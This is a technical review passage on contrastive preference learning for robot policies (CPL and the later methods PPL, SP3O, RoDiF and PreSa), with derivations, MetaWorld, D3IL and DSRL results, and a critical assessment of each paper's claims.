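Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited preferences from a labeller whose choices, including their noise, follow the regret formula, and a policy network flexible enough to represent that policy.

A short argument shows why. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the labeller's for every pair of segments. Take two segments that differ only in their last action. Everything before that action cancels, so the match forces the learned advantages α log π of the two actions to have the same gap as the true ones. This holds for every pair of actions, so in each state the learned advantages can differ from the true ones only by a constant. But the probabilities in a state must add up to one, which leaves no room for a constant other than zero. (The printed proof sums over the last action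 instead, and as written that step is valid only with a discount factor of 1, the value Hejna and colleagues use in their experiments.)

CPL can learn how much better one action is than another only if the preference labels are noisy, meaning that people occasionally choose the worse action. If a labeller always prefers the same action, the loss keeps falling as the other action's probability approaches zero, and that action's implied advantage goes to minus infinity.

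A second result, which the paper calls consistency, is that the advantages CPL learns are always the optimal advantages for some reward function, regardless of the amount of data. For any policy π, if the reward is defined as r(s, a) = α log π(a|s), the maximum-entropy objective only penalises departures from π, so π is the optimal policy for that reward.

Hejna and colleagues present consistency as a benefit of training the policy directly. A network that outputs advantages would have to satisfy the constraint that exp(A/α) sums to one over the actions in every state, which is hard to enforce when actions are continuous, whereas a policy satisfies it automatically. This is convenient, but it provides little reassurance about behaviour, because the argument holds for any policy that gives every action some probability, including an untrained network with random weights.

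### Where the lost probability goes

With limited data, many policies can minimize the loss equally well, and some of them perform terribly. Dividing both segment probabilities in the worked example by ten, to 0.02 and 0.006, leaves the predicted preference at 0.769 and the loss at 0.262. But the policy is now much less likely to take the recorded actions and, because its probabilities must add up to one, more likely to take actions that nobody recorded or judged.

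The log-probabilities of every action in every state can be listed as one long vector. Each comparison becomes a row of a matrix X, with γᵗ for each action in the preferred segment, −γᵗ for each action in the rejected one, and zeros elsewhere. The loss depends on the policy only through the product of X and this vector, so adding any vector that X maps to zero (any vector in its *null space*) to the log-probabilities does not change the loss. The null space is large because there are usually far more state-action pairs than comparisons.

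Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two actions and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the loss, but so does (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which usually chooses the third action even though the data contain no information about it. CPL can favour such an action because its loss does not penalise doing so, whereas offline Q-learning can make the same mistake by overestimating the action's value.

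The remedy is the weight λ that CPL takes over from DPPO, applied here to the rejected segment's log-probabilities:

$$L_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)}=\log\Big(1+\exp\Big[\lambda\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]\Big).$$

With λ = 0.5, the policy with segment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.06 has a loss of 0.800, and the one with 0.02 and 0.006 has a loss of 1.584. In the three-action example, the losses are 0.88 for the sensible policy and 1.43 for the one that favours the unknown action. Hejna and colleagues prove in general that, of two comparisons with the same original loss, the one whose segments are less likely under the policy always has the higher loss when λ is below 1.

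After this repair, the loss is no longer the likelihood of the labels under the regret formula, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. The resulting bias can be small. For example, if there are only two actions, one of them wins three quarters of the comparisons, and α = 1, the original loss is minimized when that action has a probability of 0.75. With λ = 0.5, the minimum is at about 0.77.

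### How close CPL comes to DPPO

CPL and DPPO have very different justifications, but on robots their losses look alike. For the MetaWorld experiments, Hejna and colleagues used a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a chosen action π(s). They computed the log-probability of a recorded action as −‖π(s) − a‖², the squared distance between the two. With γ = 1, the loss becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\Big[\alpha\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+}\lVert\pi(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2-\lambda\sum_{\sigma^-}\lVert\pi(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

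DPPO's loss has the same form but uses averaged distances where CPL uses summed squared distances. Squaring makes a noticeable difference. Suppose both segments consist of one action from the same state, the preferred motor command was 0.3, and the rejected one was 0.1. DPPO's loss is lowest when the policy outputs exactly 0.3. CPL's loss with λ = 0.5 is lowest at 0.5, which is as far above the preferred command as the rejected one is below it. With λ = 0.75 the minimum moves to 0.9, and with λ = 1 there is no minimum, so the policy would keep moving away from the rejected command indefinitely.

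CPL therefore extrapolates from the comparison: if 0.3 beat 0.1, it favours values even larger than 0.3. In a full dataset, other comparisons pull the policy back, but the example shows why λ matters so much. Extrapolation could help CPL outperform the best recorded behaviour, but it could also make the policy overshoot into actions nobody has tried.

### Six tasks for a robot arm

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six MetaWorld tasks: picking an object from a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task they trained a policy, aiming for a success rate of about 50 percent, and recorded 2,500 attempts with noise added to the actions. The actual success rates ranged from 16 percent for the button to 60 percent for the drawer. They then cut 64-step segments from these recordings.

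Hejna and colleagues generated all the preference labels with an oracle instead of human raters. The oracle was a policy and Q-function trained to 100 percent success with Soft Actor-Critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm. They used it to estimate each segment's regret and labelled the segment with less regret as preferred.

The CPL experiments used two kinds of dataset. The *dense* one has 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million comparisons. The *sparse* one has 20,000 segments but uses each only once, for 10,000 comparisons. The robot received either a list of numbers describing the state or a 64-by-64-pixel image.

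The main competitor was P-IQL, which first trains a reward model on the labels and then runs IQL. The first version of *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) reports the success rates below, in percent, from four training runs per method with state inputs and three with image inputs. The last row gives simple means over the six tasks.

| Task | States, dense: P-IQL | States, dense: CPL | States, sparse: P-IQL | States, sparse: CPL | Images, dense: P-IQL | Images, dense: CPL | Images, sparse: P-IQL | Images, sparse: CPL |
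|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 70.6 ± 4.1 | 80.0 ± 2.5 | 75.0 ± 3.3 | 83.2 ± 3.5 | 83.7 ± 0.4 | 80.0 ± 4.9 | 80.0 ± 2.3 | 78.5 ± 3.1 |
| Button | 16.2 ± 5.4 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 19.5 ± 1.8 | 29.8 ± 1.8 | 22.1 ± 0.8 | 27.5 ± 4.2 | 27.2 ± 4.1 | 31.3 ± 1.6 |
| Door | 69.0 ± 6.2 | 80.0 ± 6.8 | 79.0 ± 6.6 | 77.9 ± 9.3 | 68.0 ± 4.6 | 73.6 ± 6.9 | 74.8 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 2.1 |
| Drawer | 71.1 ± 2.3 | 83.6 ± 1.6 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 79.1 ± 5.0 | 76.0 ± 4.6 | 80.3 ± 1.4 | 80.3 ± 1.2 | 79.5 ± 1.4 |
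| Plate | 49.6 ± 3.4 | 61.1 ± 3.0 | 55.5 ± 4.2 | 56.4 ± 3.9 | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 57.3 ± 5.9 | 54.8 ± 5.8 | 61.0 ± 4.2 |
| Sweep | 60.6 ± 3.6 | 70.4 ± 3.0 | 73.4 ± 4.2 | 81.2 ± 1.6 | 67.7 ± 4.4 | 68.3 ± 4.8 | 72.5 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 1.8 |
| Average | 56.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL performed best relative to the alternatives on states with dense labels, where it led on all six tasks and by 10 points on average. Its average lead was 5 points on states with sparse labels, 3 points on images with dense labels, and half a point on images with sparse labels. In that last setting, P-IQL scored higher on four of the six tasks, though mostly by margins well within the noise.

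CPL did more than copy good behaviour, since imitating only the best 5 or 10 percent of recordings, chosen by their true reward, averaged about 48 percent success. Hejna and colleagues also ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that interacts with the environment during training. PPO did not consistently beat CPL even with 3.84 million extra steps of interaction, although they found PPO hard to tune.

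### Why the gap is widest with dense labels

Hejna and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss benefits from many comparisons per segment because they provide more informative pairs. The table supports this only weakly. On states, CPL averaged 67.9 percent with sparse labels and 66.6 with dense ones. Its lead over P-IQL was wider with dense labels because P-IQL fell from 63.1 to 56.2.

The dense and sparse datasets also differ in size, so a cleaner test fixes the number of segments at 5,000 and varies the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except plate sliding, while P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse. Judging by the training logs, P-IQL's reward model was underfitting. On door opening, its loss was close to zero with 2 comparisons per segment and ended near 0.16 with 16.

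Hejna and colleagues tuned all the methods at 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings when they added more. They interpret P-IQL's decline as a drawback of having more parts to tune, which is fair. But training the reward model for longer might have closed some of the gap, so the 10-point lead may overstate the gain from direct learning.

The image results suggest something similar. P-IQL did better from images than from states, even though images are harder to learn from. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which randomly shifts each image and could not be applied to states. Some of P-IQL's deficit on states may therefore come from too little regularisation of its value function. The policy networks, however, all used the same dropout rate, unlike those in the DPPO experiments.

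The other ablations had smaller effects. On drawer opening, CPL performed well at every value of α and λ that Hejna and colleagues tried, and a better choice of λ would have improved on the reported score. They also tried replacing λ with a term that rewards imitation, but λ worked better. Another variant kept λ and measured the policy's probabilities relative to those of a reference policy trained by imitation. Before training on preferences, they trained CPL to imitate all the segments. The first version of the paper reported that this tends to help, but the later version reported that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

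All the scores are the peaks of learning curves. Hejna and colleagues tested the policies regularly during training, averaged the scores across neighbouring checkpoints and then across training runs, and reported the highest point. They explain that supervised methods overfit sooner than IQL, so a fixed stopping time would penalise CPL. Someone with recorded data but no simulator would find it harder to locate that peak.

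### An experiment built on CPL's own assumption

The main caveat is that the oracle labelled segments by regret, which is how CPL assumes people choose. The experiment therefore tests whether CPL can learn from labels that fit this assumption, but it provides no evidence that human labels fit it.

Hejna and colleagues argue that regret labels do not, in principle, put P-IQL, the two-stage baseline, at a disadvantage, even though it assumes summed rewards. When a reward model trains on regret labels, the "reward" it learns approximates the optimal advantage. Maximising that advantage leads to the same optimal policy, and it should be easier than maximising the original reward because each advantage value already accounts for future rewards. But the argument requires an accurate reward model, and according to the logs, P-IQL's was not always accurate.

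Regret was hard to measure even with an oracle. To get good labels, Hejna and colleagues had to modify MetaWorld to make the goal visible to the robot. They then tried several ways to calculate the advantage, which are equivalent in theory but gave different results in practice. They chose to add up the rewards and the change in state value over the whole segment, because this usually agreed best with the other methods. If segments are hard to rank by regret even with a trained Q-function and access to the true reward, it is optimistic to expect people to rank them reliably.

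The hand-written rewards behind the labels also have problems. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) uses the same six tasks and again takes its labels from a trained Q-function instead of people. On door opening, its method achieved the highest return but a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecise reward function that a policy can exploit. An oracle trained on such a reward may prefer segments that earn reward without opening the door. CPL had mixed results with human labels for simulated walking robots.

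### Practical limits

CPL requires the labeller's discount factor, γ, because it weights the steps in the loss. With γ = 0.99, the last step of a 64-step segment counts for about half as much as the first, and with γ = 1 they count equally. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that a discount factor would be hard to communicate to a labeller. The labeller's discount factor also determines which actions look optimal to them. In the toy example, stepping first returns 2 + 2γ and lunging returns 3, so a labeller with γ below 0.5 would prefer to lunge.

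CPL uses a lot of memory on long segments because calculating the loss for one comparison requires running the policy on every step of both segments and keeping the results until the gradient is computed. Hejna and colleagues trained on batches of 96 comparisons, or 12,288 states per update. For images, they cut the batch to 48 comparisons with sparse labels and 32 with dense ones. CPL still trained faster than P-IQL because it has only one network.

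The number of labels is also a problem, because no person will make 3.1 million comparisons. A perfectly consistent labeller could sort 2,500 segments with about 25,000 comparisons, but real labellers contradict themselves. Even the sparse dataset needs 10,000 comparisons, twenty times as many as the largest sets of human labels that Kim and colleagues collected for the locomotion tasks.

Like DPPO, CPL cannot identify which actions made a segment good, so it also reinforces any stumble in a preferred segment. In theory, comparisons with other segments that contain the same stumble would correct this. But in a finite dataset of continuous motor commands, no two segments are likely to contain exactly the same stumble, so the correction depends on how well the network generalises from similar ones. The loss also does not account for which policy produced the recordings, so CPL can learn a poor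 policy's habits as if they were the labeller's preferences.

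## Repairs to contrastive learning: data source, label errors and safety limits

CPL ignores where a recording came from, allows only for the kind of labelling errors its preference formula predicts, and trains the robot to be dangerous if people prefer a dangerous segment. Four later methods address these problems. PPL and PreSa add terms to CPL's loss, while SP3O and RoDiF adapt losses designed for language models.

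### Blaming chance for a clumsy policy

Suppose a robot can deliver a cup by crossing a narrow plank or by taking a longer route. The longer route always earns a reward of 10. A skilled policy crosses the plank and earns 20, but a clumsy one falls off and earns 0. If the recordings contain one skilled attempt and three clumsy ones, the plank earns 5 on average. A learner with no record of which policy made each attempt may treat the outcome as random and choose the longer route. But the outcome depended on skill, so the best plan is to cross the plank as the skilled policy does.

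In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Taehyun Cho and colleagues call this mistake *likelihood mismatch*: the learner blames chance in the environment for a bad outcome that a poor behaviour policy caused. CPL scores an action by Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which assumes that the best policy takes over afterwards. Their method, PPL, instead uses the value of the action when the behaviour policy π carries on:

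$$-\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

If we ignore the bonus for unpredictability, the skilled robot gets a score of 20 − 20 = 0 for deciding to cross, and the clumsy one gets 0 − 20 = −20. CPL would give both a score of 0.

CPL goes wrong on such data when a labeller rejects a clip because the robot is about to fall. The regret model assumes that labellers penalise only the misstep itself.

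To train a policy on the new score, PPL has to express it through action probabilities. Suppose the robot follows π for one move and the best policy after that. Since Q* = V* + α log π*, the value of doing so, including the bonus for unpredictability, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^*-\alpha\log\pi\big]=V^*-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi^*}\Big].$$

The last expectation is the KL divergence from π to π*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical. So every move under the behaviour policy costs α times the divergence at that state, and adding up these costs over the future gives

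$$-\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\alpha\Big(\log\pi^*(a_t|s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{l\ge1}\gamma^l\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_{t+l})\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_{t+l})\big)\Big).$$

The first term is CPL's score. The second subtracts a penalty for how badly the behaviour policy continues. Suppose the best policy chooses the plank with probability 0.8 and then places its foot correctly with probability 0.9, while the clumsy policy places its foot correctly only half the time. The divergence at that second move is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. With α and γ equal to 1, CPL scores the decision to cross at log 0.8 = −0.22 for either policy. PPL lowers that to −0.73 for the clumsy robot. Because the lower score already accounts for the clip losing its comparison, training does less to make crossing unlikely.

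PPL puts the trainable policy in place of π* and, like CPL, applies the logistic function to the difference between the two segments:

$$L_{\text{PPL}}=-\log\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^-}\text{Reg}^{\pi^-}-\sum_{\sigma^+}\text{Reg}^{\pi^+}\Big).$$

Calculating the penalty exactly would require new recordings from every step of every segment, so Cho and colleagues use the rest of the segment as the only sample. They average log(π/π_θ) over the next L recorded actions, where π_θ is the policy in training. When L = 0, PPL is the same as CPL. If the behaviour policy is unknown, they treat it as if it chose each recorded action with probability 1.

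### Does knowing the behaviour policy help?

Cho and colleagues used the same six MetaWorld tasks as the CPL experiments but made new recordings. The *uniform* data come from a policy that succeeds in about half its attempts. The *mixed* data add recordings from a policy that succeeds in 20 percent. The table shows simple means over the six tasks, in percent. "Imitation" is supervised fine-tuning, which copies every preferred segment. P-IQL is the two-stage baseline.

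| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, dense labels | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Uniform, sparse labels | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense labels | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse labels | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL had the best average on all four datasets, with about 6 percent of P-IQL's parameters. But P-IQL beat PPL on 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, including door opening on all four datasets, which contradicts the paper's claim that PPL was consistently better. Much of PPL's average lead over P-IQL came from bin picking, where it led by up to 36 points.

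The comparison with CPL is harder to interpret. On the recordings from the original CPL experiments, the two methods performed similarly. PPL averaged 65.0 percent with dense labels and 63.1 with sparse ones, while a rerun of CPL averaged 64.0 and 61.9. On the new recordings, CPL did worse than imitation. Hejna and colleagues had cut their recordings off after a success, but Cho and colleagues did not, and the new labels were probably noisier. The settings also list a dropout rate of 0.25 for the CPL rerun and 0 otherwise, so CPL may have lacked this protection against overfitting on the new recordings.

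Likelihood mismatch cannot fully explain PPL's lead over CPL. PPL was already 17 to 21 points ahead on uniform data, which come from a single policy, and mixing in the weaker policy widened the gap by only 5 or 6 points.

One version of PPL assumes the behaviour policy was deterministic, so each recorded action has probability one. The logarithm of one is zero, so π disappears from the loss, leaving CPL's sum of log-probabilities plus an average of the same log-probabilities over the next L steps. Except near the start of a segment, each action then counts about twice, which has the same effect as doubling α. Although this version contains no information about the behaviour policy, it did only slightly worse than full PPL on uniform data, so the policy labels evidently contributed little there. It did much worse than full PPL on mixed data, which is better evidence that knowing the source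 of a recording helps.

The labels came from an expert's Q-function, so they seem to measure regret as CPL defines it. No one has tested whether people judge a segment the way PPL assumes.

PPL is easier to use when the robot collects its own data, because the behaviour policy is then known. In Cho and colleagues' online runs, PPL trained from scratch and reached success rates comparable to those of PEBBLE, a two-stage method that explores before it receives any labels. Performance was sensitive to which segments the labeller saw. When the data is a recording of a person using a controller, the action probabilities are unknown, so PPL has to use the version that did poorly on mixed data.

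### Estimating a gradient from short clips

SP3O also assumes a labeller who foresees the clumsy robot's fall. Assmus and colleagues score a segment of L steps by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where Q̂ is the labeller's estimate of what the policy on screen will earn from the last recorded action onwards. The estimate may be off by up to ν in either direction. The logistic function of the difference between two such scores gives the probability of preferring one segment. (The paper also prints the regret model, with a minus sign that would make people prefer the worse segment, but SP3O does not use that formula.)

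SP3O collects new data in each round, whereas CPL learns from a fixed dataset. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts the recordings into segments and pairs them at random. The two segments in a pair can start in different states. Labellers then judge every pair many times, because SP3O needs an estimate of how much better one segment is. If 37 out of 50 answers favour the first segment, applying the inverse of the logistic function to 0.74 gives an estimated difference in score of D = log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. With a single answer, the estimated probability would be 0 or 1 and D would be infinite.

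SP3O then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

$$D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_k|s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k|s^1_k)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_k|s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k|s^2_k)}.$$

π_ref is the policy that made the recordings, π_θ is the one in training, and π_old is the same policy one update earlier. The fractions are *importance weights*. If the new policy would take a recorded action twice as often as π_ref did, the action counts double, as it would in a recording of the new policy. The average therefore estimates, without a reward model or Q-function, how much better π_θ is than π_old. When D is positive, following its gradient makes the actions in the first segment more likely, and when D is negative, it makes them less likely.

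Multiplying many ratios together is risky. If the policy becomes just 5 percent more likely to take each action in a 50-step segment, the segment's weight rises by a factor of 11.5. SP3O uses PPO's safeguard of limiting each ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, but the product can still vary widely over 50 steps. The proof that segments give the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, also applies only while π_θ equals π_ref. After a few updates, SP3O needs new recordings and labels.

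### How long should a clip be?

A short clip forces the labeller to guess most of the future. With long clips, the labeller gets through fewer of them in the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the estimated value of a policy, which holds with probability 1 − δ when the labeller watches N steps in total:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

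Lengthening the segments from 5 to 50 steps multiplies the first term by √10, or about 3.2. With γ = 0.99, it shrinks the factor on the labeller's error from 0.96 to 0.61. A larger N makes longer segments practical. In tests on the simulated half-cheetah, averaged over 4,000 training runs, the best segments were likewise longer when the labeller could watch more steps.

In their main robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that avoid a reward model. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs, P3O uses a loss similar to SP3O's on whole recordings, and ZPG changes the policy at random and keeps the changes that labellers prefer. The experiments did not include CPL or any two-stage method, so they cannot show whether SP3O improves on CPL or on learning a reward.

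The test used an ant, a half-cheetah and a swimmer, with 100 training runs for each setting. As episodes got longer, SP3O's average reward per step rose for the ant and the swimmer and held steady for the half-cheetah. Online DPO improved on the ant but declined on the other two, while ZPG declined on all three. At the longest horizon, SP3O outperformed the other methods on every robot with at least one of its three segment lengths, but the test doesn't show which length to choose in advance. Assmus and colleagues excluded robots whose episodes often end early, so the results provide little evidence about walkers that fall.

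SP3O was allowed to show the labeller only as many steps as Online DPO and P3O, so that it would not get more information than they did. Those two methods each compared 45 pairs of whole recordings per update. (ZPG compared only 25 pairs.) But the simulated labeller calculated Q̂ from the rewards that the robot earned after the segment ended, so a label on a five-step segment could reflect hundreds of steps that a human viewer would never see.

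The method also needs far more answers than people could supply. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the viewing allowance permits 900 pairs of 50-step segments per update. At 50 answers per pair, that is 45,000 answers per update and 4.5 million over the 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest using AI feedback or a trained preference model, but concede that such a model could have the same problems as a reward model.

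They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021, to produce less toxic text. SP3O split each continuation into sentences and compared them in random pairs, while Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations of the same prompt. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied the labels. For a given divergence from the original model, SP3O reached lower toxicity than Online DPO and about the same toxicity as P3O, but it was faster than P3O on longer texts. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, while the other two methods needed more.

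This test does not follow the theory closely. SP3O replaced D with +1 or −1, kept the original model as π_ref throughout, and labelled each sentence by its own toxicity without estimating what would follow. Toxicity is often visible in a single sentence, but sentence-level labels would be much harder to give for a mathematical proof, where a sentence's value may depend on a step three paragraphs later.

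### Wrong labels and diffusion policies

CPL has to calculate the probability of each recorded action. That is easy for a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a chosen action, but many robots now use *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and remove noise in small steps until an action remains. These policies can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Their action probabilities are hard to calculate because countless sequences of intermediate values can end in the same action, and its probability is the total over all of them.

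Vatsa and colleagues avoid this calculation by treating each noise-removal step as a decision in its own right. Each step is an ordinary Gaussian, so the log-probability of one complete sequence is a simple sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a^{K-1},\dots,a^0\,|\,a^K,s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s),$$

where a^K is the initial noise and a⁰ the final action. Their method, RoDiF, compares these log-probabilities with those of the pretrained policy, as DPO does. For a winning and a losing action, the difference in score is

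$$\Delta=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_w^{k-1}|a_w^k,s_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_w^{k-1}|a_w^k,s_w)}-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_l^{k-1}|a_l^k,s_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_l^{k-1}|a_l^k,s_l)}.$$

The sum can be computed only if a diffusion policy made the recording and someone saved the intermediate values, so it can't be computed for human demonstrations.

RoDiF also makes a stronger assumption than CPL about what a preference means. Its derivation covers two actions in the same state, but people compare whole recordings. Vatsa and colleagues therefore pair the two recordings step by step and assume that the action in the preferred recording is probably better at each step. After the first few steps, the robot may be in quite different states in the two recordings, and the state-value terms then no longer cancel.

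The second part of RoDiF deals with wrong labels. Imagine that each comparison casts a vote for every policy that agrees with it. If labellers never made mistakes, the right policy would receive every vote. With three comparisons, one of them mislabelled, it gets only two, and a rule that demands all three would exclude it. RoDiF accepts a policy if it gets at least a share 1 − c of the N votes, where c is an upper estimate of the error rate. To make this trainable, it replaces the yes-or-no votes with logistic functions:

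$$L_{\text{RoDiF}}=-\log\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{logistic}(\Delta_i)-(1-c)N\Big).$$

The inner logistic function limits the damage from a wrong label. If the policy contradicts a label with Δ = −5, DPO's loss still pushes Δ up with 99 percent of its maximum force, so one bad label can exert a strong pull throughout training. A logistic vote has a slope of only 0.007 at that point. At the start of training, every Δ is zero and all votes have the same slope of 0.25, so the majority of labels determines which way the policy moves. The contradicted minority then gradually loses influence, including any correct labels in it.

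The threshold, (1 − c)N, instead scales the gradient by the same factor for all comparisons. Once the votes are well above it, the gradient almost vanishes. In Vatsa and colleagues' tests with 20 percent wrong labels, RoDiF worked when c matched or slightly exceeded the error rate, but c = 0.8 was too high. The formula suggests that this is because the pretrained policy gives each comparison half a vote, so the total of N/2 already exceeds the threshold of 0.2N before the policy has learned anything.

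### RoDiF with up to 30 percent wrong labels

Vatsa and colleagues tested five tabletop tasks from the D3IL benchmark. They wanted the robot to do each task in a particular way, such as passing obstacles on the left or stacking red, then blue, then green. A rule sorted the recordings into winners and losers. The program then formed every possible pair and reversed some labels at random. The table shows how often, in percent, the fine-tuned policy did the task in the preferred way.

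| Task | Before fine-tuning | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing blocks | 19.6 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Sorting blocks | 22.8 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Aligning a box | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Stacking blocks | 26.1 | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 |

Wrong labels did little harm in most tasks, although stacking lost about ten points. With correct labels, the ordinary DPO loss did about as well as RoDiF, but its performance fell faster as errors increased. Sorting remained difficult even with perfect labels. RoDiF did not generally make the robots better at completing tasks. Success rose from 78 to 88 percent in obstacle avoidance with correct labels but fell from 58 to 53 percent in pushing. The box-alignment policy succeeded in 5 percent of attempts before fine-tuning and 12 percent afterwards, so its preferred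 style had little practical value.

Vatsa and colleagues compared RoDiF with three variants of DPO on obstacle avoidance. With 20 percent wrong labels, RoDiF succeeded in 86 percent of attempts, CPO in 77 percent, IPO in 49 percent and SimPO in 10 percent. Label errors were not SimPO's only problem, because its success rate fell to 43 percent even with correct labels, well below that of the pretrained policy. The reported standard deviation of these scores is exactly zero, which suggests a single training run.

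Random reversals are a mild form of error. In obstacle avoidance, each of the 20 winning recordings was compared with 20 losing ones, so with 30 percent of labels reversed, a winner would still be preferred in about 14 of its 20 comparisons. A labeller who consistently misjudges one kind of movement would be wrong about the same recordings every time. RoDiF cannot correct such errors if they affect most of the relevant comparisons. When Vatsa and colleagues reversed more than half the labels, the policy adopted the wrong style.

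Choosing c also requires some idea of the error rate. In obstacle avoidance and pushing, Vatsa and colleagues adjusted c to the error rate they had introduced. In the other three tasks they fixed it at 0.45. Using a fixed value is more realistic, and it worked tolerably well.

### A separate label for safety

Even accurate preferences can teach unsafe behaviour. If people prefer the car that reaches its destination sooner, CPL will favour fast driving, even when it nearly causes a crash. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore ask labellers two questions: which of two segments does the task better, and whether each segment is safe.

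Their method, PreSa, uses the preferences in a CPL loss and the safety labels in a constraint. It first scores each segment by how much more likely it is under the trained policy than under a reference policy that imitates the recordings:

$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\big].$$

It then compares the score with the average score z of the recorded segments. A safe segment, with label y = +1, should be above average, and an unsafe one, with y = −1, below it. The logistic function turns this into the probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly, and PreSa requires this probability to average at least δ. The loss is

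$$L_{\text{PreSa}}=L_{\text{CPL}}+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w(y)\big(\delta-\operatorname{logistic}\big(y(\psi(\sigma)-z)\big)\big)\Big],$$

where w(y) balances the numbers of safe and unsafe segments. The multiplier μ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when it has room to spare, so no one has to fix the balance between safety and preference in advance.

If an unsafe segment scores 1 above the average, the probability of classifying it correctly is 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, below a δ of 0.95. The segment would have to score about 2.9 below the average to reach 0.95. With β and γ equal to 1, its probability relative to the reference policy must then be about 1/19 of that for a segment with an average score.

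The constraint applies to recorded segments and does not directly limit the harm the policy does when it acts. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the constraint on a large dataset will probably come close to meeting it on new segments, and conclude that it will remain safe in use. But the proof assumes the new segments come from the same source as the old ones. It does not cover the unrecorded situations a trained policy can reach by making its own choices.

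### Safer driving, at a price

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks in which robots, drones and cars must earn rewards while keeping a "cost", such as the number of collisions, below a limit. They took 10,000 pairs of segments per task and generated both kinds of label from the true rewards and costs. They based the preferences on summed reward instead of the regret that CPL assumes, arguing that both lead to the same policy when rewards are frequent.

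PreSa kept the average cost within the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks for which the paper gives detailed results. The two-stage baseline, which learned reward and cost models and then trained a policy with an algorithm called CDT, did so on 4. PreSa's greater safety came with lower reward. On the four ball and drone tasks, its average reward was 0.28 on a normalised scale, against 0.53 for the two-stage method.

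The learned reward and cost models were probably not the main reason the baseline failed. When CDT received the true rewards and costs, it still exceeded the limit on 8 of the 10 tasks from SafetyGym, one of the benchmark's three parts. On those 10 tasks, imitating only recordings that were safe from start to finish gave a higher average reward than PreSa (0.27 against 0.22) and a lower cost (0.63 against 0.78). This imitation method needs true costs for whole recordings, but it is much simpler than PreSa.

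PreSa's safety also depends on settings that are hard to choose from recorded data alone, without testing the policy. On a task where a drone flies in circles, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, but at δ = 0.85 it was still 1.13, above the limit of 1. Gong and colleagues describe PreSa as robust to α and β, which control how closely it follows the reference policy, but in their rolling-ball results the cost varied sharply with α. It was 0.10 at α = 0.4, 2.80 at α = 0.6 and 0.12 at α = 0.8.

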